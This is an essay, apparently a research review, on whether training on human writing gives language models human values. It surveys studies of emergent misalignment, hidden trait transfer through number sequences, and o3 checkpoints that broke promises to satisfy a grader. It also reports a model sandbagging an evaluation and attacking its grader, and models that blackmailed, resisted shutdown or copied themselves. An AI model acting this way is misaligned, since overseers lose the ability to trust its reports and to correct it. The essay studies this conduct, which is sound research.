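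Talkie's moral views have been studied much less than its knowledge. The closest thing to a measurement is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Talkie had to complete each sentence by judging the behavior good, bad or neither and giving a reason. Its verdict leaned the same way as the public's on five of eight items from Gallup polls first asked between 1936 and 1969. A model that approved or disapproved by coin toss would match the public on five or more of the eight over a third of the time.

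Yakura and colleagues mainly studied people's ideas about the past. They had 240 British and American adults predict the verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current model, and talk with the model they were assigned. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those assigned talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned GPT-5.5. Participants evidently found talkie's morals worse than they had expected. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size and post-training as well as in training text, so the comparison doesn't show that the old books alone caused the larger drop.

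Post-training makes talkie's own views harder to identify. Levine and colleagues taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference works, to avoid modern assumptions. But they then had one version of Claude grade its replies and another hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this influenced its behavior, and an earlier version of talkie answered in bulleted lists after the process. Claude may have partly shaped talkie's moral verdicts too.

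Models without such help reproduce the attitudes of their training text more directly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. A small model continued the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. A larger one wrote what looked like population analysis, with invented and contradictory numbers. The larger model continued a neutral opening about news from Warsaw with a birth notice. Because the heading was close to a request for antisemitic text, this result supports only the weakest reading, that models can reproduce what people valued and hated.

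There is also some doubt about whose attitudes old texts record, partly because most people in 1900 published nothing. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them, and that the surviving record is a biased sample.

Talkie's base model and its modern twin offer a much better experiment than any yet reported. Researchers could ask both models about matters on which opinion has changed since 1930, such as whether wives should have jobs, and others on which it has hardly changed, such as repaying a favor. If pretraining sets a model's values, the two should disagree about the first kind and agree about the second. Giving both models the same post-training would then show how much of the difference it removes. Suppose the old model approved of wives having jobs in 20% of its answers and the modern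 one in 80%, and that after post-training the figures were 70% and 85%. The gap would have shrunk from 60 points to 15, a reduction of three-quarters.

To make the test fair, the modern twin would need to learn from modern text with errors like those in talkie's scanned books. Scanning software misreads many letters in old books, and Levine and colleagues found that models learn much less efficiently from such text, even after some cleaning. Some of talkie's odd opinions may therefore just be the mistakes of a weaker model.

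### Whose values finished models express

Modern AI assistants agree with each other more than one would expect given how varied their makers are. The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested on Reddit dilemmas made almost exactly the same choices as a small group of Americans. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite 2025 research that found that Chinese models usually take American center-left political positions, except on subjects that China censors. Their makers presumably didn't plan this.

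Levine and colleagues suggest that the similarity arises because nearly all current models learned from the web or from the output of models that did. Some patterns that researchers attribute to language models in general may instead come from this shared body of text. The Chinese models' politics could therefore come from English-language web pages or from American chatbots' answers.

To separate the effects of training text from those of post-training, researchers can give the same survey questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it, and compare both sets of answers with those of people in several countries. If the assistant answers like Americans, the cause is the training text when the base model already did so, and otherwise the choices its developers and graders made in post-training. However, a base model has no opinions of its own, and will answer like a Polish villager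 or a Californian student depending on how the prompt begins. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as its answer, for example by averaging over many openings that give no hint of nationality.

Comparing finished models can show that one kind of post-training differs from another. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared versions of OLMo, an open model, by asking each what a person should do and what a person would do. The difference between the two answers varied with the model's size and with whether its makers had trained it to follow instructions or to reason at length.

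The same study compared a wider set of models with people on whether to report somebody. The models' decisions closely matched people's, but the weight they gave to particular moral concerns did not always match. On loyalty they agreed fairly well with people, while on care the correlation was negative on average. Agreement on choices is good evidence that a model behaves as if it held human values, but weaker evidence of what it will do in new situations, where different reasons may lead to different choices.

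A model can also favor its maker without being asked to. Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, described an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, its maker. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect.

### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

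Surveys of this kind mostly collect a model's opinions about situations it is not part of. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares those opinions with what the same model does when it has to act. Each scenario pressures the model to do something it has judged to be wrong, and a matching version removes the pressure. If the model behaves well only in the second version, the pressure probably caused the bad behavior in the first. Ignorance of the moral rule can't explain it, because the model had already judged the act to be wrong.

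This paper directly tests the difference between the weakest and strongest readings. Its main conclusion, stated in its title, is that post-training determines whether models act on their own moral judgment. If so, human writing may give a model moral judgment without making the model act on it.

### Small lessons with broad effects

Post-training can also change far more about a model than its developers intended. Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterward it gave malicious advice, deceived people and sometimes praised the Nazis, though the training examples included none of this. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

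Evans's leading explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would write such code. Human writing contains few characters who sabotage programs but are otherwise kind and honest, so a generally malicious character fits the examples more easily. When OpenAI repeated the study, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

In a second experiment, the team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical answers, such as a favorite composer or kind of soup. Each answer could have been true of many people, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began giving Hitler's name as its own and expressing his political views, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training. A company that checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

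If this explanation is right, pretraining gives a model knowledge of many characters, good and bad, and later training leads it to act as one of them. That is close to what the Cosmos Institute essay claimed, except that further training may easily change which character the model adopts. The experiments test the strongest reading of the essay's claim, that a model really takes on honesty and kindness from human writing. Such a model should not lose those values after training on code, so the results are good evidence that these models' values were not that firmly established.

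It is difficult to verify that the damage has been undone. In another experiment, most of the training examples were ordinary recipes, and only the fish and seafood ones contained something poisonous. The resulting model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. Evans's team also tried retraining models on good behavior and giving them an innocent explanation for the bad examples. The models then passed ordinary tests but still often misbehaved when a question resembled the original training.

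Good conduct may spread in a similar way. OpenAI reported in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations also improved its conduct on other tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). The trained model behaved better in areas outside its training and was harder to push into a bad character. The effect was much weaker on two newer models, perhaps because they already behaved well or because the training examples were not good enough to improve them.

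This supports the idea that training can instill something broader than a list of rules. It is weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining alone, since the improvement came from later rewards.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Evans's group also found that a trait can pass between models through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers associated with owls, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too.

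The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Evans suggests that a liking for owls slightly changes how a model generates numbers, and that a closely related model trained to match those numbers partly recreates the change that produced them. The effect also occurs in tiny neural networks, so it doesn't depend on language.

The finding matters in practice because companies often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones. A developer could delete every visibly bad answer from a misaligned model's output and still pass on its faults to the new model. The finding is also a reason for caution about the second reading of the pretraining claim, because a model that behaves as if it held a value may not have got it from anything a human reader would recognize in its training text.

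### Working for the grader

Companies now train their leading models heavily by reward, often on coding problems that a computer can grade. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that only does what scores highly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained copies of a model, each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then put each copy in a situation where it could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

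They applied this to copies that OpenAI had saved during the training of its o3 model.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies kept the promise less often in the first column, where the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the difference was large for the late copy. A model that cared about its developers' wishes would have kept the promise more often there. The late copy's reasoning often mentioned the grader.

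To check whether the later copy was just better at absorbing documents, Højmark and colleagues also taught the copies that different authorities preferred different styles of code, such as double quotation marks. As training went on, the copies increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

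This is one of the most direct tests of the strongest reading, because it rewards the model for acting against a value and measures how the model responds. It resembles Kelman's method of varying who would see a student's answers. When the late copy was honest, its honesty was mostly compliance. However, these copies had no safety training, so the figures may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

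Reward training does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on copies of Olmo 3 from before and after its reward training and found no such change. This was a course project on one model. Olmo may have had too little reward training for the tendency to develop, or something about o3's training may have been unusual. Training a model specifically to cheat does seem to strengthen the tendency. In Højmark and colleagues' study, an open model that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's wishes by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

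### Why some traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for such changes that separates the pressures making a trait more or less common during reward training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what will earn a reward. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a simplified model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make thinking about reward dominant even if a language model hardly ever does it at first.

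In a small invented example, each type of task has its own habit that succeeds only on that type, while one general strategy, guessing what the grader wants, succeeds on all of them. Each habit starts with a weight of 100 and the general strategy with a weight of 1. Training lasts 12 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of whatever succeeds on that round's task.

| Types of task | Rounds for each type | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of the general strategy | Share of answers using the general strategy |
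|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 409,600 | 4,096 | 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 39% |
| 3 | 4 | 1,600 | 4,096 | 72% |
| 12 | 1 | 200 | 4,096 | 95% |

With only one type of task, the habit stays stronger than the general strategy. With twelve, the model practices each habit in only one round but practices the general strategy in every round.

Sincerely trying to do what the user wants would succeed in every type of task, just as trying to please the grader would, so varied tasks would favor both strategies equally. Trying to please the grader does better only when the grader rewards something the user would not want or misses good work. If this argument is right, accurate grading matters at least as much as varied tasks.

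The starting weights matter too, and pretraining largely sets them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, explores how a model's state before reward training affects the results. It describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's existing tendencies get more chances to earn reward. In the example above, if the general strategy had started with a weight of 0.01 instead of 1, its share after training on twelve types of task would be 17% instead of 95%. Text about well-behaved AI could therefore have a lasting effect, even if it instilled no firm value, by making honest work the first thing a model tries.

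## Whether the human evidence carries over to language models

Writers on AI can draw three conclusions about language models from the failures of upbringing and indoctrination. The pessimistic one is that training on human text will not give a model human values, because values grow out of inborn machinery, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, and a language model lacks that machinery.

The optimistic argument also starts from the failures of upbringing and indoctrination. On this view, people resisted their lessons because they already had drives of their own, such as ambition or love for their children. An untrained model has no drives, so nothing in it would resist training.

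According to the mixed conclusion, a language model has no drives, but it has to reproduce the effects of its writers' drives to predict its training text well. Those drives include envy and self-interest as well as kindness.

All three conclusions assume that human nature caused the failures, which the evidence only partly supports. The reluctance of Taiwanese couples raised together is good evidence for it, but the Soviet failure is weak evidence because the adults set such a bad example. If their example was the main cause, a model should learn more from what people do in its training text than from what the text praises.

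### How the learners differ

| | A person under instruction | A model in pretraining | A model in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the start | Hunger, fear, affection, a wish for approval | None | Tendencies left by pretraining |
| What changes the learner | Rewards, felt through inborn drives | Errors in predicting text | Example answers and a grader's scores |
| Teacher's access to the learner's internals | Almost none | Can alter everything, understands some of it | The same |
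| Can the learner leave? | Often | No | No |
| Can the learner feign? | Yes, and many do | It has nothing to gain by it | Yes, if it can tell what the grader wants |
| Amount of material | Part of one lifetime | Tens of thousands of lifetimes | Much less than in pretraining |
| Variety of material | A few families, schools and towns | Nearly every kind of writing | Mostly conversations and tasks |

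The second row matters most for the pessimistic conclusion. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behavior. If the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. A person listening to a friend may also predict the next word, but saying it takes commands to the mouth and throat, and there is no simple way to translate the prediction into those commands.

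Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to, and that this desire comes from innate rewards. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, but avoid it if the skateboarder is someone they despise. A base model copies both kinds of people, and admiration plays no part. So a model can pick up people's ways without the innate rewards that a child may need.

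Language models also train on far more text than a person could take in. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 80 years takes in about 580 million words. Ten trillion words would fill about 17,000 such lifetimes, in line with the "tens of thousands" that Byrnes mentions in Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026). A Soviet pupil heard the official morality at school and saw a different one at home, while a model learns from the propaganda, the jokes about it and what historians concluded. No teacher therefore controls what a model is exposed to in the way a commune controls a child's surroundings.

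Developers have far more access to the learner than any teacher or jailer had. A camp commander could only guess at a prisoner's state of mind. The Cosmos Institute essay describes research in which Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. But developers who can change a model may still not know which change would make it honest.

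Models in later training resemble people most in feigning. According to the Cosmos Institute, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos model had apparently done worse than it could on at least one evaluation to look less suspicious. Prisoners in Korea also worked out what their captors wanted to see.

### Alien drives and human concepts

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated their argument in a talk that December. The argument is that training favors whatever behavior scores well, so a model ends up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce it. The world that best satisfied those drives would seem worthless to people, and a superintelligent model could bring it about. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which favored people who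 passed on their genes but left them wanting many other things instead.

In an essay on the book, Carlsmith replies that this comparison leaves out pretraining. Natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A pretrained model has concepts of helpfulness and honesty before anyone rewards it for being helpful or honest, so later training can build motives around them. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks having the concept early makes caring more likely.

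He also accuses some pessimists of counting evidence on one side only. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users, and these pessimists took that as a sign that alignment is hard. He argues that they should then treat the many later chatbots that did nothing similar as a sign that it is easier than they feared.

That is a fair complaint, but good conduct in familiar situations is weak evidence here, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a model with alien drives to behave well where training rewarded it. Conduct in unfamiliar situations is better evidence, and it is mixed. Carlsmith thinks good behavior has carried over to new situations fairly well, but models that Evans's team trained to write insecure code became malicious more generally.

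Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that models' motives are alien, but he also replies that safety may not require human-like motives. An image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a model with odd motives could be safe if it followed instructions and reliably refused to seize power. Whether pretraining instills human values would then matter less, but this argument is not evidence that it does. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic soon after writing the essay and was speaking only for himself, still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in machines smarter than people.

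### A learner with nothing to defend

The optimistic conclusion fits well with the theory in Heylighen (2026), *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, so they evolved ways to tell good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen also traces the human desire for power to evolution, since animals had to compete for food and mates.

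A language model has no body to keep alive, and if its electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that models have "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values", and that people needn't fear that models will want to dominate anyone. He thinks models still absorb ethics from text, because authors usually write what their readers will find acceptable. For example, a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong" or "evil".

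Psychologists define a value by what it does, whether it is acquired or inherent. By that definition, a preference for honesty that lasted and guided a model's choices under pressure would count as a value, even though the model had acquired it. Researchers can test Heylighen's claim that acquired preferences lack the persistence that a living body gives to values. The evidence so far is mixed, since the concern for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh produced soon faded, while the good conduct that Tice and colleagues produced partly survived post-training.

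Heylighen is less convincing about what the training text contains. Crime novels, war memoirs and extremist forums are also human writing, and a model has to predict what their villains will say. A model with no wish to survive could still act like a character who has one. Carlsmith mentions experiments in which models deceived people, resisted being shut down or tried to copy themselves. The models mostly did so to finish a task or for some other goal people could recognize, so these cases are poor evidence for alien drives. The cases also show that a model can behave dangerously without a body to protect.

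Competition might also supply the drives that models lack. *The Selfish Machine* starts from the idea that intelligence and survival are separate in AI, then considers an objection from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies are already competing over AI systems, and that this competition will favor selfish systems, as natural selection did. Heylighen instead expects users to favor submissive systems that flatter them. Both could be partly right, since a model that flattered users to stay in use would be both useful and selfish.

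### Raising a model

Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that an AI's training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and design it starts from. Part of the argument is that successful systems tend to converge. Different image classifiers, for example, all develop curve detectors. Viteri expects values to converge too, because they are built out of concepts.

Viteri imagines octopuses that have invented the same kind of AI as humans have. They would first have needed factories, worldwide trade and some way of trusting strangers, so he thinks their values would by then be reasonably human. This is a weak basis for optimism about AI, because large-scale cooperation doesn't require kindness to outsiders. Viteri himself expects AI to become competent before it becomes wise, and imagines one later regretting that it killed people in its youth.

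Byrnes objected in the comments that an upbringing does nothing until somebody specifies how the learner responds to it. A loving family could not change a rock by raising it. A program that wandered the house looking for a chessboard and then played against itself for ten years would learn only chess. Children, by contrast, play with each other because they have a drive to. Even a model trained to predict video of family life would not have a childhood. If it received a signal meaning "I am hungry", it would learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger would not help it predict what the camera shows next.

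Viteri answered that programmers have to shape the learning process, but only lightly. He is partly right about language models. Someone has already specified how they respond to text, so the choice of text can matter a great deal. But what works on children may not work on language models, because a bedtime story affects a child partly through the child's affection for the person reading it.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose adding that missing relationship by rewriting the training data as the experiences of a single "I". The model would learn from an account of somebody reading *Moby Dick* instead of from the bare text. A kind grandfather might explain forestry while teaching the "I" to care for the forest. Lessons would progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas in medicine and law, and the text would express the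 chosen values from the first word.

They hope that knowledge and values would then be difficult to separate. They acknowledge that developers would have to commit to a set of values at the start, that customers may prefer a neutral base model, and that rewriting so much text would probably require existing models. Those models would pass on the values they got from their own post-training, and perhaps hidden traits as well, as in the experiment in which one model passed a liking for owls to another through sequences of numbers.

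The proposal includes no experiment, but other results bear on it. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same effect by adding text about well-behaved AI only at the end of training, which suggests that starting from the first word is less important. Among humans, most children raised in the Unification Church left it despite the early start.

The content of the training text may matter more than when in training it appears. In one of Aydin and colleagues' sample dialogues, a grandfather says that others will be kind to a child if the child is kind to them. A model could learn from this that the reason to be kind is to get something in return, and stop being kind when it gets nothing.

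### Inheriting human motives

Roger Dearnaley makes the fullest case for the mixed conclusion in *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*. He argues that natural selection left every person with interests of their own, so no one is completely aligned with anyone else. He says training a model on human writing amounts to distilling such people into it, so the model learns what they value and also how they deceive and seek power.

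Dearnaley's *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that a model about as capable and as selfish as a person would be manageable, because police, courts and contracts already deal with selfish people. But a far more capable one, it adds, could evade all of these, and the record of dictators shows how people tend to behave when nobody can check them.

His remedy is to train on artificial text in which AI characters always act for the good of humanity. The human characters would have to remain realistic, because a model that had learned only about saintly people would not understand the people it was supposed to serve. Markers in the text would distinguish AI speakers from human ones, and developers would then keep the model in the AI role.

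In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that language models behaved very differently from people in games played for money. GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, came closer to maximizing its own payoff. These differences suggest that models don't simply inherit human motives, but both models had been through post-training, which could have pushed them in either direction.

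Base models are a better test of what the text alone does. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a March 2026 study that compared base models with the assistants made from them. In games with several rounds, where players can return favors or retaliate, the base models predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one. In games played only once, the assistants predicted better. This fits the idea that pretraining captures the full range of human conduct and that post-training narrows it. But a model can predict spite accurately without being spiteful.

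The Cosmos Institute also sees human motives in the misconduct of Mythos, which attacked a program that was grading its work after the program rejected a submission. The essay compares such behavior to a desperate professional cutting corners. But cheating doesn't require human motives. Byrnes recalls a Tetris-playing program that had not been trained on any text and still learned to pause the game forever to avoid losing. The finding about desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence, because Anthropic traced that pattern to pretraining and showed that it affected what the model did.

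Dearnaley is more hopeful in *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* (2026). He estimates that a passable description of human values would take roughly a gigabyte, which is far too much for programmers to write by hand but easy for models to learn from text. He thinks the main danger is a powerful AI that understands what people want but doesn't care.

### Post-training as re-education

Prison camps and cults tried to change people whose characters had already formed. Pretraining doesn't start with a formed mind, since the model's weights start as random numbers. Post-training is the closer parallel because it comes after pretraining, uses far less material, and rewards the model for responses that a judge approves of.

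On this view, the human evidence predicts that much of what a model learned in pretraining will survive post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) found an example in reward models, which companies often train to score an assistant's answers as people would. Reward models are usually built from a pretrained language model. Those built from Llama favored agency, roughly getting ahead, while those built from Gemma favored communion, or getting along. The difference remained when both kinds were trained on the same human preferences by the same method, and when the amount of preference data changed. A developer who thinks of post-training as re-education should therefore also consider the values a reward model inherited from its own pretraining.

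In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses invented numbers to explain why pretraining has so much influence. Suppose an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular difficult proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and all the later stages raise it to 30%. Pretraining contributes about 156 doublings and post-training about 8, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings. In the interview with Liron, Byrnes cites a study suggesting that reward-trained models seldom find an answer that the original model would not find in a thousand tries, a factor of about ten doublings. He adds that researchers outside the companies may not know the latest methods.

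The parallel with re-education fails in some ways. Lifton's prisoners went home to people who rejected their new beliefs, whereas a model has no earlier community to return to. But its users can similarly work against its training with prompts. Dearnaley cites a mathematical result that if a model can still produce a behavior after post-training, some prompt will make that behavior very likely, and post-training can only make the shortest such prompt longer.

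Developers can also continue the training for as long as they like, which is why Byrnes is pessimistic about the future even though he credits imitation for the decency of current models. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a base model's behavior into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and everything else. In human writing, most people who act kindly are not plotting anything, so the first kind is much more common than the second. Training on human approval removes much of the third kind, but both kinds of niceness earn approval, so the ratio between them stays the same. Training that rewards success by any means can then favor betrayal.

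Suppose lasting niceness starts out 25 times as common as the treacherous kind, and each round of reward training gives treachery a 10% advantage. After 34 rounds, the two would be about equally common. With no advantage, the ratio would stay at 25 to 1 regardless of how long training lasted. Byrnes expects better grading to reduce the advantage but doubts that grading can eliminate it. The copies of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader are evidence for this worry, though Olmo did not show the same change.

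In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. He imagines millions of models sealed in a box for thousands of years to develop new sciences. They would have no human text about those sciences, so they would need another way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever got results, the influence of pretraining would gradually fade. Byrnes expects ASI to come either from language models changed in this way or, more likely, from a different kind of AI that never learned by imitation.

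A commenter objected that human inventors also keep what works, and that social instincts restrain most of them. A good enough imitator might reproduce the restraint along with the inventing. Byrnes replied that models imitate what a person knows at a given moment much better than how the person learns and changes over months. Even if he is wrong about what models can do, it would remain unclear whether they would keep their restraint. That depends mainly on whether mistreating people makes it easier to get the results that training rewards.

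Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Byrnes could accept much of their argument and still expect disaster, because he thinks companies will not be satisfied with imitation.

### How much the human failures should count

The Soviet failure would have been likely whether or not pretraining can instill human values. Suppose its probability was 0.8 if the pretraining claim is true and 0.9 if the claim is false, and that someone starts with even odds. The chance that the claim is false, given the failure, is:

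(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 = 53%

So the failure raises a neutral person's confidence by only three percentage points. It would take 19 independent failures of the same strength to raise it to 90%. Failures in communes, camps and state schools are not independent, because whatever makes one unsurprising on both hypotheses, such as the sacrifice selflessness requires, usually applies to the others.

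A finding is more useful for deciding between the two hypotheses if it would be much more likely under one than under the other. The probabilities below are guesses, and each row starts again from even odds.

| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet schools did not produce selfless citizens | 0.8 | 0.9 | 53% |
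| Psychopaths taught empathy learn to fake it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 57% |
| Models turn malicious after training on insecure code | 0.3 | 0.8 | 73% |

Psychopaths are a more useful human case because they seem to lack some of the social drives that other people have, yet grow up among the same people and hear the same lessons. Byrnes mentions in passing that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others end up making them better at faking it. If careful follow-up studies confirm this, it would support the pessimists' premise that lessons cannot create concern for others where the drive is missing. It would still be better evidence about reward training than about pretraining, since psychopaths, like everyone else, learn from rewards.

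Other findings about humans bear on the premise that inborn drives limit what teachers can achieve. The kibbutz and the Unification Church are more informative than Soviet schools, because the adults there had made real sacrifices for what they taught, and many of their children still drifted away. Adoption studies count against the premise, since parents passed on some egalitarianism to children who did not share their genes.

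Testing whether a learner can do without those drives requires experiments on models. The Cosmos Institute says it would count against its own view if developers could align a system that had never learned from anything human as easily as they align a language model, because human text would then be contributing little. No human case could provide that comparison, because even a psychopath was once a child who got hungry and wanted things from other people.
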